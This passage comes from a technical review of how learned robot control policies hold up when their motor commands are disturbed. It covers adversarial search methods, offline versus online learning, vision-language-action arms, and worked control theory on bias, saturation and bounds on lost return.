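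The attacks disturbed some motors more than others. On the lander, the up-down thrust received most of the disturbance in nearly every episode. In one episode, the lander touched down, then lifted off and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel and losing reward. Another policy for the same lander, trained by a different method, crashed immediately under attack, which ended the episode before it could lose much more reward. The disturbance that produces the lowest return is therefore not always the one an engineer would consider most dangerous.

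Neither attack is guaranteed to find the true minimum. Lee and colleagues cite a theorem under which this kind of search approaches a local minimum, where no small change to the disturbance lowers the reward further, so a much worse disturbance could exist elsewhere. The theorem requires the errors in the estimated reward to behave like independent random noise, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to verify.

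### Valuing an action when later actions will also be disturbed

Both attacks rely on estimates from a policy that trained without an adversary. Such an estimate can be misleading about a state that is safe only as long as nothing else goes wrong. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace it with a Q-function that includes the worst disturbance at every later step:

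Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's command in that state. Unlike an ordinary Q-function, this one assumes that the adversary disturbs the next command as harmfully as the budget allows. Because the same function appears on both sides of the equation, it also accounts for the worst disturbance at every later step.

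For example, suppose an adversary can choose between two disturbances to a walking robot. The first immediately reduces the reward by 5 and leaves the robot steady. The second immediately reduces it by only 2 but leaves the robot off balance. If there is no further disturbance, the robot loses 1 more unit of reward while regaining its balance, so an ordinary Q-function gives total losses of 5 and 3, and the adversary picks the first. But suppose a further disturbance would reduce the reward by 5 if the robot is steady and by 20 if it is off balance. The total losses are then 10 and 22, so the adversary should pick the second.

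Q_adv appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation does not give it directly. The worst-case Bellman operator takes any estimate of Q_adv, puts it into the right-hand side and returns a new estimate. Nie and colleagues prove that each use of the operator multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, about 460 repetitions reduce the error to 1% or less of its starting value, whatever the first estimate was. The estimates therefore converge on the true value of the policy under its strongest adversary.

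That proof assumes exact calculation. In practice, Nie and colleagues train a neural network to approximate Q_adv and search for the worst δ with 15 to 20 small gradient steps, so the attack they find is only approximately the worst. This attack still lowered returns more than the same search with an ordinary Q-function (see the next section).

The method assumes a fixed budget ε at every step. The adversary has no reason to wait, because it cannot carry unused budget forward. The look-ahead attack allows a budget shared across steps, but it estimates harm as if no later disturbance would follow. In principle, one could combine the two by adding the remaining budget to the state, but the function to learn would be larger.

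### Training an adversary with a goal of its own

An adversary can also learn by trial and error, with the robot and its policy treated as part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the disturbances, and its reward can be the robot's return with the sign reversed. Nie and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires a lot of additional simulation, but it allows any reward, including one for causing a specific outcome the attacker wants.

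In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to bring a simulated robot to a place the attacker chose, while the robot's own policy tried to reach a different place. At each step, the adversary earned a reward equal to how much closer the robot had moved to the adversary's goal, and it lost 1 if the robot was at the robot's own goal. Reaching the adversary's goal earned 1. The attack is query-based, meaning the adversary learns from the policy's outputs and does not need to see inside the network.

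The task is difficult because the policy keeps correcting the robot's course, so the adversary has to learn disturbances that work despite the corrections.

It often succeeded. The researchers tested a simple robot that turns and moves forwards and backwards, and a car with two independently driven wheels. They counted arrivals at each goal in episodes of 1,000 steps, placing a new pair of goals after each arrival. The table gives the averages for goals at least 1.0 apart.

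| Robot | What the adversary observed | Arrivals at the adversary's goal | Arrivals at the robot's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | Commands and distance to its goal | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| Simple robot | The same, plus the policy's sensor inputs | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Car | Commands and distance to its goal | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Car | The same, plus the policy's sensor inputs | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Adversaries with less information did better. The researchers suggest that the commands already contained the information the adversary needed and that the extra inputs made learning harder. The training runs support this, since on the simple robot four of five adversaries without the sensor inputs learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of five with them. The averages therefore partly reflect how often training succeeded, and longer training might make the extra information useful.

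Among 20 policies for the car that differed only in their random starting point, some were much harder to attack than others. Those that often commanded the maximum or minimum value resisted the adversary best, possibly because a motor already at its limit cannot go any further, so a disturbance in that direction has no effect. But constantly switching between extremes wears out real machinery, so this is not an attractive defence.

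### Searching for harmful fixed gains

Otomo and colleagues restrict the adversary much more. It chooses one gain for each joint before the robot starts walking and cannot change it afterwards. In the formula a' = clip(Λa + b), the bias b is zero and each λ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.3, a joint always delivers between 70% and 130% of the commanded torque. Because ε is a fraction of the command, it is not directly comparable with the budgets above.

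The researchers wanted to find weaknesses before a fault exposed them. They chose fixed gains because modelling errors and worn parts also stay roughly constant. Fixed gains also make the search much smaller. For an eight-joint robot in a 1,000-step episode, it covers eight numbers instead of the 8,000 needed to choose a separate disturbance for each joint at every step.

To judge a set of gains, they ran 100 simulated walks and averaged the returns. They compared three ways of choosing what to try next. Random search draws each set independently. Numerical gradient descent changes one joint's gain slightly at a time to see how the return responds, then moves all the gains in the direction that lowers it. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and improves them as follows:

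1. It starts from the most harmful gains found so far and adds a scaled difference between two other candidates chosen at random. If the best gain for a joint is 1.4, the others are 1.3 and 1.1, and the scale is 0.8, the result is 1.56.
2. It cuts any gain outside the allowed range back to the limit, which would be 1.5 if ε is 0.5.
3. It mixes the new gains with those of an existing candidate, taking most joints from the new set.
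4. It simulates the mixture and keeps it if the average return is no higher than that of the existing candidate.

(The published procedure mixes before it cuts, which gives the same result.) None of this requires gradients or knowledge of the policy's network, but with 120 candidates for the eight-joint robot, one round takes at least 12,000 simulated walks.

Otomo and colleagues tested Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, and Humanoid, a two-legged one with 17. On the Ant, differential evolution found more harmful gains than the other two methods in the same computing time, and the return fell significantly when ε was 0.3 or higher. On the Humanoid, the gains found by differential evolution made no difference to the return, even when ε was 0.5.

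The most harmful gains for the Ant mostly strengthened its motors, so a test that only weakened motors would have missed them. With ε at 0.5, six joints on three legs delivered between 33% and 49% more torque than commanded, while the fourth leg stayed close to normal. The largest increases were on the leg that did most of the work, where the extra force pushed the body upwards and the robot tended to fall.

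Part of the lost return may come from the torque penalty in the Ant's reward, which grows with the square of the executed command. Raising every torque by 45% would more than double that penalty even if the robot walked normally. The animations do show falls, but the return alone cannot separate their effect from that of the higher penalty.

### Why was the Humanoid unaffected?

Otomo and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. The first is that the Humanoid fell often during training and so learned not to fall, while the Ant could stand easily on four legs. The second is that the Humanoid has fewer feet on the ground, so changes in joint torque affect its walking less.

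Results from other robots count against the second explanation, because having few feet did not protect them. Under Nie and colleagues' strongest adversary, a standard policy for the one-legged Hopper lost more than half its return, and one for the two-legged Walker2d lost more than two thirds. Both robots should also have fallen often while learning, so these results do not fit the first explanation well either. The comparison is indirect, however, because that adversary added a new disturbance at every step, and a policy that fails under it might still cope with fixed gains.

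The experiment's reward functions may also explain the difference. The Humanoid receives 5 units of reward for each step, regardless of its speed, while the Ant receives 1. A Humanoid that stays upright but walks less well therefore keeps most of its return. This could hide clumsier walking, but not frequent falls, because a fall ends the episode and stops the reward. The torque penalty is also five times smaller for the Humanoid.

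On the Humanoid, differential evolution did no better than random search. There may be no harmful gains to find, or they may be so rare among the possible combinations for 17 joints that the search missed them.

Finally, the result may depend on the particular policy rather than the robot. In the 2020 study by Lee and colleagues, 20 policies for the same car varied widely in how well they resisted attack. If the Humanoid's policy often commanded maximum torque, raising the gain would have changed little, but Otomo and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Training several policies for each robot, and measuring falls and distance walked as well as return, would help separate these explanations.

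### Altering actions while the policy is learning

All of these attacks target a policy that has finished training. An attacker who can alter commands during training can instead change what the policy learns, and the effect remains after the attack ends. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make a policy learn behaviour the attacker has chosen.

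The attacker leaves the learner's action alone if it is close to the one the attacker wants, and otherwise replaces it with the most harmful action available. The learner does not observe the replacement, so it attributes the poor result to the action it chose. After enough trials, the attacker's preferred behaviour appears to be the best available.

In the simplest version, the attacker already knows which action is worst in each state. In the black-box version, the attacker searches for it by dividing the range of possible actions into two parts, trying actions from each and repeatedly subdividing the part that seems worse. Luo and colleagues prove that, if the learning algorithm adapts well enough to a changing environment, the number of altered actions grows more slowly than the number of training steps, so the attacker has to intervene in a shrinking share of steps.

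They tested both versions on a slider moving along a rail and on a vehicle moving in a plane. For the slider, they counted a match when the policy's command fell within 0.0625 of the attacker's choice on a scale from −1 to 1, a window that covers at most a sixteenth of the possible commands. After training, more than 98% of commands matched. For the vehicle, the share exceeded 98% with one learning algorithm and was between 71% and 84% with another. These tasks last only ten steps per episode, so it remains unclear how well the method would work on a walking robot.

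### What access does each method require?

Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses the internals of the policy's network and black-box if it does not. A black-box attack may still need a good simulator or a copy of the policy.

| Method | Access to the policy | Preparation | Needed during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Inside of the network | None | State and command at every step |
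| Look-ahead | Inside of the network | A working copy of the environment | The same, plus a simulation of the coming steps |
| Worst-case Q-function | Its outputs in many states | Training on simulated steps and rewards | State and command at every step |
| Learned adversary with a goal | A copy or substitute to query | Five million training steps in the 2020 experiments | Command and distance to the adversary's goal |
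| Fixed gains | Ability to run it in simulation | Many thousands of simulated walks | A way to set each motor's gain once |
| Manipulation during learning | None (black-box version) | None | States, commands and rewards throughout training |

A company testing its own policy has all of this access, so it can reasonably use white-box methods. An outside attacker would find some of them hard to use. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, for example, the look-ahead attack updated its copy of the environment by replaying every action since the start of the episode. That works in a repeatable simulation, but on a real robot the attacker would have to estimate the current state from sensors and finish the calculation within one control step.

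Fixed gains are much easier to apply because an intruder could change the settings in the motor drives once and would not then need to read the robot's sensors or intercept its commands. The intruder would still need a copy of the policy and an accurate simulator to find gains that cause a fall.

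## How much performance do learned policies lose?

A policy with no special defence can lose almost none or most of its performance to disturbances of the same maximum size, depending on how they are chosen. In one simulated test on a four-legged robot, random errors in the motor commands reduced the return by 2%, while the most harmful errors reduced it by 87%. Robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations can be even more fragile, and small random errors alone can make them fail about half their tasks.

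### Walking robots in simulation

Nie and colleagues measured these losses on policies from two standard training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy that picks its actions with some randomness, while TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one that always gives the same command in the same state. The researchers disturbed the commands in four ways:

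- Random noise gives each motor a new disturbance at every step, anywhere between −ε and ε.
- Full-size noise gives each motor either −ε or ε, chosen at random.
- An adversary with an ordinary Q-function chooses the disturbance that does the most harm if nothing else goes wrong afterwards.
- An adversary with a worst-case Q-function also allows for the disturbances it will add later.

For the last two, they trained new Q-functions for each policy, so each policy faced an adversary fitted to its own weaknesses. Their appendix lists an ε of 0.15 for the Ant and 0.2 for the other robots, with commands ranging from −1 to 1. They appear to have used these values for testing, because the main scores for Walker2d match those of a separate test at 0.2. On the A1 quadruped, whose torque limit is 33 newton-metres, an ε of 0.2 would allow an error of 6.6 newton-metres at every joint.

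| Robot | Algorithm | No disturbance | Random noise | Full-size noise | Ordinary Q-function | Worst-case Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 3435 | 719 |
| Ant | PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3953 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3155 | 2145 | 2134 | 1110 | 621 |
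| Hopper | PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1551 | 1473 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 5984 | 2941 |

These are average returns over at least ten training runs, and the runs differ a lot. TD3's average return on the Ant without disturbances has a standard error of 815, so the 101 points it lost to random noise could easily be due to chance.

Each row separates the effect of a disturbance's size from the effect of its direction. Random noise is on average half as large as ε allows, and it reduced the return of five of the seven policies by less than a tenth. Full-size noise also has a random direction, and it reduced return by 8% to 37%. The adversary with an ordinary Q-function is limited to the same size but chooses the direction, and it reduced return by 38% to 82%.

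Allowing for later disturbances raised the loss to at least 54% on every robot, but the increase varied. TD3's loss on the Ant rose from 38% to 87%, while PPO's loss on the Hopper rose only from 51% to 54%.

A test with random noise alone would therefore make most of these policies look far safer than they are. They may tolerate random noise partly because they were trained with it. During training, TD3 adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its own commands to discover better ones. The test noise on Walker2d is close to that, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Training noise cannot be the whole explanation, because TD3 lost a third of its return on the Hopper under the same test noise.

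Nie and colleagues also varied ε for the TD3 policies on Walker2d, which scored 3953 without disturbance.

| ε | Random noise | Full-size noise | Ordinary Q-function | Worst-case Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3947 | 3835 | 3576 | 2492 |
| 0.2 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 3764 | 2356 | 960 | 359 |
| 0.4 | 3465 | 1508 | 480 | 95 |

The strongest adversary did more harm at a budget (ε) of 0.1 than random noise did at 0.4. Losses also rose steeply with the budget. With an ordinary Q-function, the adversary cut the return by 10% at 0.1 and by 51% at 0.2. A policy that passes a test at one budget may therefore fail at a slightly larger one, and the test gives little information about where the steep drop begins.

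### Policies learned from fixed datasets

TD3 and PPO learn online, by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded actions and results, which is useful when trial and error on a robot would be slow or dangerous. But there is reason to expect offline policies to be fragile, because they see only the mistakes in the dataset, whereas online policies make many mistakes during training and learn to recover from them. Most offline algorithms also discourage the policy from straying far from the recorded actions.

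Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) compared three offline algorithms with three online ones in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. They disturbed the motors as Otomo and colleagues had, giving each motor its own gain that stayed fixed for the whole episode. They set ε to 0.3 for the Hopper and HalfCheetah and to 0.5 for the Ant, and chose the gains either at random or by using differential evolution to search for harmful ones.

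The offline policies learned from recordings of other simulated policies. The "expert" recordings came from well-trained policies and the "medium" ones from less-trained policies. Each score below is an average across three algorithms.

| Robot | Learned from | No disturbance | Random gains | Harmful gains | Share kept under harmful gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Interaction | 3039 | 2036 | 426 | 14% |
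| Hopper | Expert data | 2533 | 1624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | Medium data | 1733 | 1389 | 649 | 37% |
| HalfCheetah | Interaction | 7187 | 5997 | 4180 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah | Expert data | 10814 | 7756 | 595 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | Medium data | 5536 | 5103 | 3281 | 59% |
| Ant | Interaction | 5641 | 4183 | 1427 | 25% |
| Ant | Expert data | 4467 | 3090 | −1280 | None |
| Ant | Medium data | 3980 | 3247 | 1711 | 43% |

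Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones and that the main cause is offline learning itself. Results for the policies trained on expert data support this for the HalfCheetah and the Ant, where harmful gains removed nearly all of the return or even made it negative. On the Hopper, online and offline policies lost about the same share of their return.

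The policies trained on medium data also learned offline, yet on all three robots they kept at least as large a share of their return as the online policies did. The dataset therefore seems to matter more than whether the policy learned by interaction.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the advantage of medium data to its variety. They sorted the recordings for each robot into 100 groups of similar states and actions. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, the expert recordings fell mostly into a few groups, while the medium recordings were spread more evenly. Varied training recordings are more likely to include states similar to those the robot enters after a disturbance.

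On the Hopper, however, the policies trained on medium data still did better under harmful gains, even though the two datasets were almost equally varied. Speed could be a second factor. Without disturbance, the HalfCheetah policies trained on expert data earned 50% more than the online ones, probably because they ran faster, and a fast gait may leave less room for error. The policies trained on medium data learned slower as well as more varied movement. Comparing policies that run at the same speed would help separate the effects of speed and variety.

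Losses also varied among the online policies. On the HalfCheetah, harmful gains reduced PPO's return by 12% and that of soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, by 63%. PPO used a smaller network and a different training set-up, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. Because the losses vary this much, an average over three algorithms is a rough guide to how any one policy will perform.

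The collapse on the Ant also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When Ayabe and colleagues reduced ε from 0.5 to 0.3, the policies trained on expert data scored 1689 under harmful gains instead of −1280, which is still a loss of 62%.

### Robot arms that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot, usually an arm. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they have the same limitation as other offline learners. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and report the share of attempts that succeed.

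Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested π0, a publicly available model that completed 96% of these tasks without disturbance. They then added five kinds of error to its commands:

| Disturbance to the command | Tasks completed by π0 |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Uniform noise | 63.5% |
| Random flips | 52.7% |
| Sudden spikes | 51.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4% |
| Constant bias | 23.0% |

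Each of these errors reduced π0's successes by at least a third, even though none came from an adversary looking for the most harmful error. Noise of 2.5% of the command range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely. Walker2d lost about 1% of its return under random noise as large as 10% of the command range. The tasks explain some of this difference, since a walking robot can carry on after an uneven step, but a gripper that closes two centimetres from a bowl has failed.

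Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also shortened to *RobustVLA*, added Gaussian noise to the commands of several models on LIBERO. The table gives the share of tasks completed at three different standard deviations of the noise.

| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| OpenVLA | 53.6% | 39.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% |
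| RIPT-VLA | 84.7% | 48.1% | 18.8% |

π0 completed 77.5% of tasks here at a noise level of 0.1, the level at which Guo and colleagues report complete failure. The two groups must have tested different things. They may have added the noise at different points, before or after software rescales the model's output, or used different kinds of noise, or fine-tuned π0 differently. Whatever the reason, their noise levels are not comparable, and it would be wrong to combine the two sets of results into one curve. They agree that success falls quickly as the noise grows.

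Guo and colleagues explain this fragility with a result from the theory of offline learning. One mistake can take the robot into a state that the demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error of a policy learned offline grows with the square of the number of steps. For a policy that learned by interaction, it grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the policy has learned to correct some of its mistakes. Tripling the length of a task could multiply the error by nine for the offline policy and by three for the other.

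Zhang and colleagues' results only weakly support this explanation. RIPT-VLA continues a model's training through interaction, with success or failure as the only reward. Under action noise, it did slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT, which learned only from demonstrations. Interaction may therefore do little to protect against disturbances in commands unless the training includes them.

Guo and colleagues also call actions the most fragile part of these systems. On average, π0 completed 44% of tasks with disturbed commands, 63% with disturbed images and 81% with altered instructions. But these averages depend on which disturbances the researchers chose and how large they made them. Dead pixels in the camera image cut success to 20.8%, lower than any of the five command disturbances did. There is also no natural way to equate the size of an image error with that of a command error. The 2022 tests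 by Glossop and colleagues gave the opposite ranking.

Attacks on camera images can also make an arm fail, but they provide little evidence about how policies handle disturbed commands. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) made small changes to the images that reach a world-action model, which chooses actions and predicts how the scene will develop. The success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. The model produced the wrong commands, and the motors carried them out correctly. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change commands after the model has produced them.

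### Does a lower return mean that the robot falls?

Return combines speed, effort and staying upright in one number, so very different behaviours can produce the same drop in return. A HalfCheetah that runs at a third of its usual speed for the whole episode may earn about as much as one that runs normally for a third of the episode and then gets stuck on its back.

Ayabe and colleagues' reward formula gives the Hopper 1 plus its forward speed at each step, minus a very small penalty for effort. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would therefore score about 1,000. Under harmful gains, the six policies trained on expert data or by interaction scored between 282 and 487, so unless they hopped backwards, they must have fallen before the episode was half over.

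With random gains, one offline policy for the Hopper averaged 2027, which is 44% below its average of 3597 without disturbance. The standard deviation between episodes rose from 93 to 1394, which suggests a mixture of nearly normal runs and early falls. If so, few episodes scored near the average, and the share of runs that ended in a fall would be a more useful figure.

The Ant results are harder to interpret. The reward has the same form, but the effort penalty is much larger, at half the sum of the squared commands. If all eight motors execute a command of 1, the penalty is 4 per step, and the robot earns positive reward only if its speed is above 3. An Ant standing still with its motors off would collect about 1,000 over the episode. If Nie and colleagues used the same reward, both of their Ant policies scored lower than that under the strongest adversary.

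A fall ends the episode, so the Ant's average of −1280 in the offline experiments probably comes from robots that stayed up for many steps while their penalties for effort exceeded their rewards for moving.

Success rates are easier to interpret because they measure whether the robot did its job, but they leave out how it failed. A gripper that misses a bowl and one that knocks it off the table each count as one failure, although only the second may break something.

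### What do robustness benchmarks cover?

These results are hard to compare largely because each group designed its own disturbances. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a disturbance of 0.2 adds up to 0.2 to any command. In Ayabe and colleagues' tests, a disturbance of 0.3 is proportional to the command, so it changes a command of 0.4 by only 0.12. But it lasts for the whole episode, and on the Hopper it reduced TD3's return by 86%, compared with 80% for the strongest adversary that Nie and colleagues used.

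Shared benchmarks could remove some of these differences. Robust Gymnasium and RobustRLlib, for example, can each disturb commands as well as observations. But results obtained with the same tools are not necessarily comparable, because researchers still choose the size and pattern of the disturbance.

Both groups that tested vision-language-action models built their tests on LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues combine five kinds of image disturbance with three levels of Gaussian action noise. Guo and colleagues apply 17 disturbances to images, instructions, surroundings and actions, and have published their code.

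Testing disturbances together can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. Zhang and colleagues tested models with a rotated camera image, with action noise of 0.1, and with both. OpenVLA completed 41.6% of tasks with the rotated image, 53.6% with the noise, and only 10.8% with both. Adding the noise to the rotated image lowered π0's success only from 49.5% to 45.9%. The separate results would not have predicted which model the combination would affect more.

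Both test suites mainly measure how well a model tolerates simple errors in the command. Neither includes an adversary that searches for the most harmful command at each step, so the success rates above are not worst cases. Guo and colleagues intend their five action disturbances to represent worn actuators as well as noise, but the results of Jo and colleagues suggest that a model could do well on either suite and still fail when a joint seizes.

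### What do simulated motors leave out?

All the walking results above come from simulators that apply the commanded torque to a joint immediately and for as long as the command lasts. Real motors respond late, heat up and have limits on their current. These differences can make a disturbance more or less harmful than it is in simulation.

The later a policy reacts, the larger the error it has to correct. If a false torque accelerates a free joint steadily, the distance the joint moves grows with the square of the time, so a policy that reacts after 40 milliseconds instead of 20 has to correct an error about four times as large. A slow actuator, however, smooths out a disturbance that changes direction at every step. A drone's rotors, for example, cannot follow commands that alternate quickly, so they would weaken such an attack.

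Ayabe and colleagues argue that delay is especially dangerous for policies that learn offline, because a policy that never acts during training cannot learn that its commands take effect late. They did not test this. The problem arises when the training data came from a simulator or from a machine with faster motors, since data recorded on the same robot already includes the delay.

Heat and current limits matter most for disturbances that strengthen a motor. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor that delivers 150% of the commanded torque produces about 2.25 times as much heat. A simulated motor can run this way indefinitely, but a real drive might cut the current to protect itself. This would end the disturbance but could leave the leg without power mid-step.

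Hardware tests avoid these approximations but are small. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for a real six-joint arm, the Fairino FR5, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as placing a cup next to a plate. Without disturbance, the policy succeeded every time. The researchers then altered the motors' calibration and interfered with the serial link that carries the commands. The gripper became imprecise, often failed to grasp a bowl and sometimes knocked it over.

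The researchers also disturbed the lighting, the camera images and the spoken instructions. Across all four kinds of disturbance, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of attempts at the first task. This rose to 60% with 50 demonstrations and 65% with 100, which fits Ayabe and colleagues' finding that more varied data makes a policy less fragile. Because the figures combine all four kinds, they do not show how much the policy improved under disturbed commands alone.

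Each kind of disturbance had 40 trials, ten per task, so a measured success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate of about 35% to 65%. Guo and colleagues left out one of their simulated disturbances, external forces on the arm, because it could have damaged the robot. The risk of damage also limits any search for the worst case on hardware, since differential evolution needs thousands of runs and is designed to find failures.

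## Why do some disturbances matter more than others?

Random errors and well-chosen errors can have the same maximum size and still differ greatly in how much return they cost. A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of the reasons:

x' = 1.2x + u

Here x is the system's deviation from where it should be, u is the executed command, and x' is the deviation one control step later. If u is zero, the deviation grows by 20% per step, like a leaning robot tipping further. With a healthy actuator, the policy u = −0.7x gives x' = 0.5x, so each step halves the deviation.

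### Feedback and persistent errors

Suppose a false command of 0.1 enters once, while x is 0. The deviation becomes 0.1, and seven steps later the policy has reduced it to less than 0.001. Without the policy it would have grown to 0.36. The policy can correct the deviation without detecting that its command was altered, because it reacts to the resulting movement. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes commands harder to attack than observations, because a policy that still receives the true state tends to counteract the disturbance at the next step.

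A constant bias of 0.1 adds a new error before the policy has finished correcting the last one. The deviation settles where x = 0.5x + 0.1, which is 0.2. If the error instead alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the deviation swings between about 0.067 and −0.067. The constant bias therefore causes a deviation three times as large, even though both disturbances are the same size at every step.

Experiments support the idea that errors which cancel out do little damage. In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) added zero-mean random noise to the commands of nine policies, trained with three algorithms on three simulated tasks. The performance of at least seven policies did not drop significantly even when the noise was nearly as large as the largest allowed command. They did not test a constant error of the same size. In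 Guo and colleagues' robot-arm tests, a constant bias was the most harmful of five command errors, although the five may not have been equally large.

A loss of effectiveness changes how the system responds instead of pushing it in one direction. If the actuator delivers a fraction λ of the command, then x' = (1.2 − 0.7λ)x. The deviation x shrinks if λ is above 2/7, or about 29%, and grows if λ is below that. At 50%, the system still recovers but needs more than four steps to halve a deviation.

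### Why a memoryless policy leaves an offset

The policy u = −0.7x outputs zero when x is zero, so it can counter a bias only after the system has drifted. A stronger response reduces the offset (u = −1.2x halves it to 0.1) but does not remove it. More generally, a policy that receives only the current x must give the same output at x = 0 with and without the bias, and that output cannot hold x at zero in both cases.

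Control engineers solve this with integral action, which adds up past deviations and corrects for the total. If z is the running total of x, the policy u = −0.7x − 0.1z lets the deviation rise to about 0.17 and then brings it back to zero. By then z has reached 1, so the −0.1z term exactly cancels the bias. However, this controller tolerates less actuator weakening, because it needs the actuator to deliver at least 33% of the command, compared with 29% without the integral term. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the value of removing the remaining error depends on the task. A walking robot may tolerate a slight drift that would make a gripper miss.

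Flight tests have shown such an offset on a real aircraft. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a learned policy flew a 3.8 kg drone about as well as a standard autopilot, except that its roll and pitch angles stayed slightly off target. Unlike a memoryless policy, this one received running totals of past errors, which it used in simulation to remove the offset. This did not work on the real aircraft, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to the simulator. Several remedies, including different integrators and training with disturbances, failed to remove the offset completely. The researchers eliminated it by estimating it in flight and adding the estimate to the requested angle.

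In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) built the integrator into the policy's output. The network produces two values for each actuator, and the command is the first value plus a running total of the second. On two electrical control tasks, this reduced the lasting error by up to 52% compared with the same training algorithm without the integrator, which is good evidence that missing memory causes part of the error. Weber and colleagues attribute the error in general to imperfect approximation and limited training time, causes that an integrator does not fix. A policy that receives a history of its movements can learn to compensate in a similar way, as a later section describes.

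### Saturation

Now suppose the policy's commands are limited to between −1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1.43, the command saturates at −1 and x' = 1.2x − 1. This is smaller than x only if x is below 5. At exactly 5 the system stays where it is, and beyond 5 no allowed command can bring it back. If an outward bias of 0.1 acts after the limit, the largest net correction is 0.9, and the boundary moves in to 4.5.

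The same error can therefore have a brief or a permanent effect, depending on the system's state when it occurs. The effect of a single false command of 0.1 soon disappears at x = 0, but at x = 4.95 the same command moves the system to 5.04, from which it never returns.

Saturation can also turn a gradual loss into a sudden one. Starting from zero, a constant bias of 0.70 leaves the system at 1.4, just inside the range where the policy can still respond in proportion. A bias of 0.72 pushes the system out of that range, and the deviation grows without limit. This could help explain why the returns of simulated walkers fell so steeply between neighbouring budgets, but those experiments did not measure how often the motors saturated.

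The effect of a bias depends on whether the command is limited before or after the bias is added. In the earlier formula, a' = clip(Λa + b), the limit comes after the bias, so a policy that can command −1.1 could still obtain the full −1. The boundary of 4.5 applies when the policy's own output cannot go below −1 and the bias is added afterward.

When an actuator saturates, a controller with integral action keeps adding to its running total of the error, even though a larger total can have no further effect. When the system returns to its target, the excess makes it overshoot. Weber and colleagues therefore move the total back in proportion to how far the command exceeds the limit. Their correction relies on the known limit, so it would not work properly if a fault made the actuator saturate earlier.

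Saturation may sometimes protect a policy, as in the car experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier. They contrast this with earlier work that found smooth policies more robust to attacks on observations. Their evidence for saturation's benefit is a correlation across 20 policies, which could have differed in other ways.

### A bound on lost return

The Q-function gives the cost of a single altered command, and these one-step losses add up to the cost of a lasting disturbance:

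1. At step t the robot is in state s_t, the policy commands a_t and the motors execute a'_t. If everything afterwards went as it should, the loss would be Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_t, a'_t).
2. The next step starts from wherever the disturbance left the robot. Q already includes the later consequences of the previous error, so only the new error adds to the loss.
3. With J for the return without disturbance and J' for the return with it, discounting and adding the losses gives J − J' = E[ Σ γ^t (Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_t, a'_t)) ].
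4. Suppose Q changes by at most L per unit of action and no disturbance exceeds ε. Each loss is then at most Lε, and the factors 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ).

The result is

J − J' ≤ Lε / (1 − γ)

Maran and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a policy that imitates an expert, with the average distance between the two policies' actions in place of ε.

The worked system can reach this bound. Let the reward be −|x| and γ be 0.9. As long as the commands stay within their limits, L is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64. For an ε of 0.1, the bound is also 1.64. Starting from x = 0, a constant bias of 0.1 lowers the discounted return by exactly this amount, while the alternating error lowers it by only 0.62.

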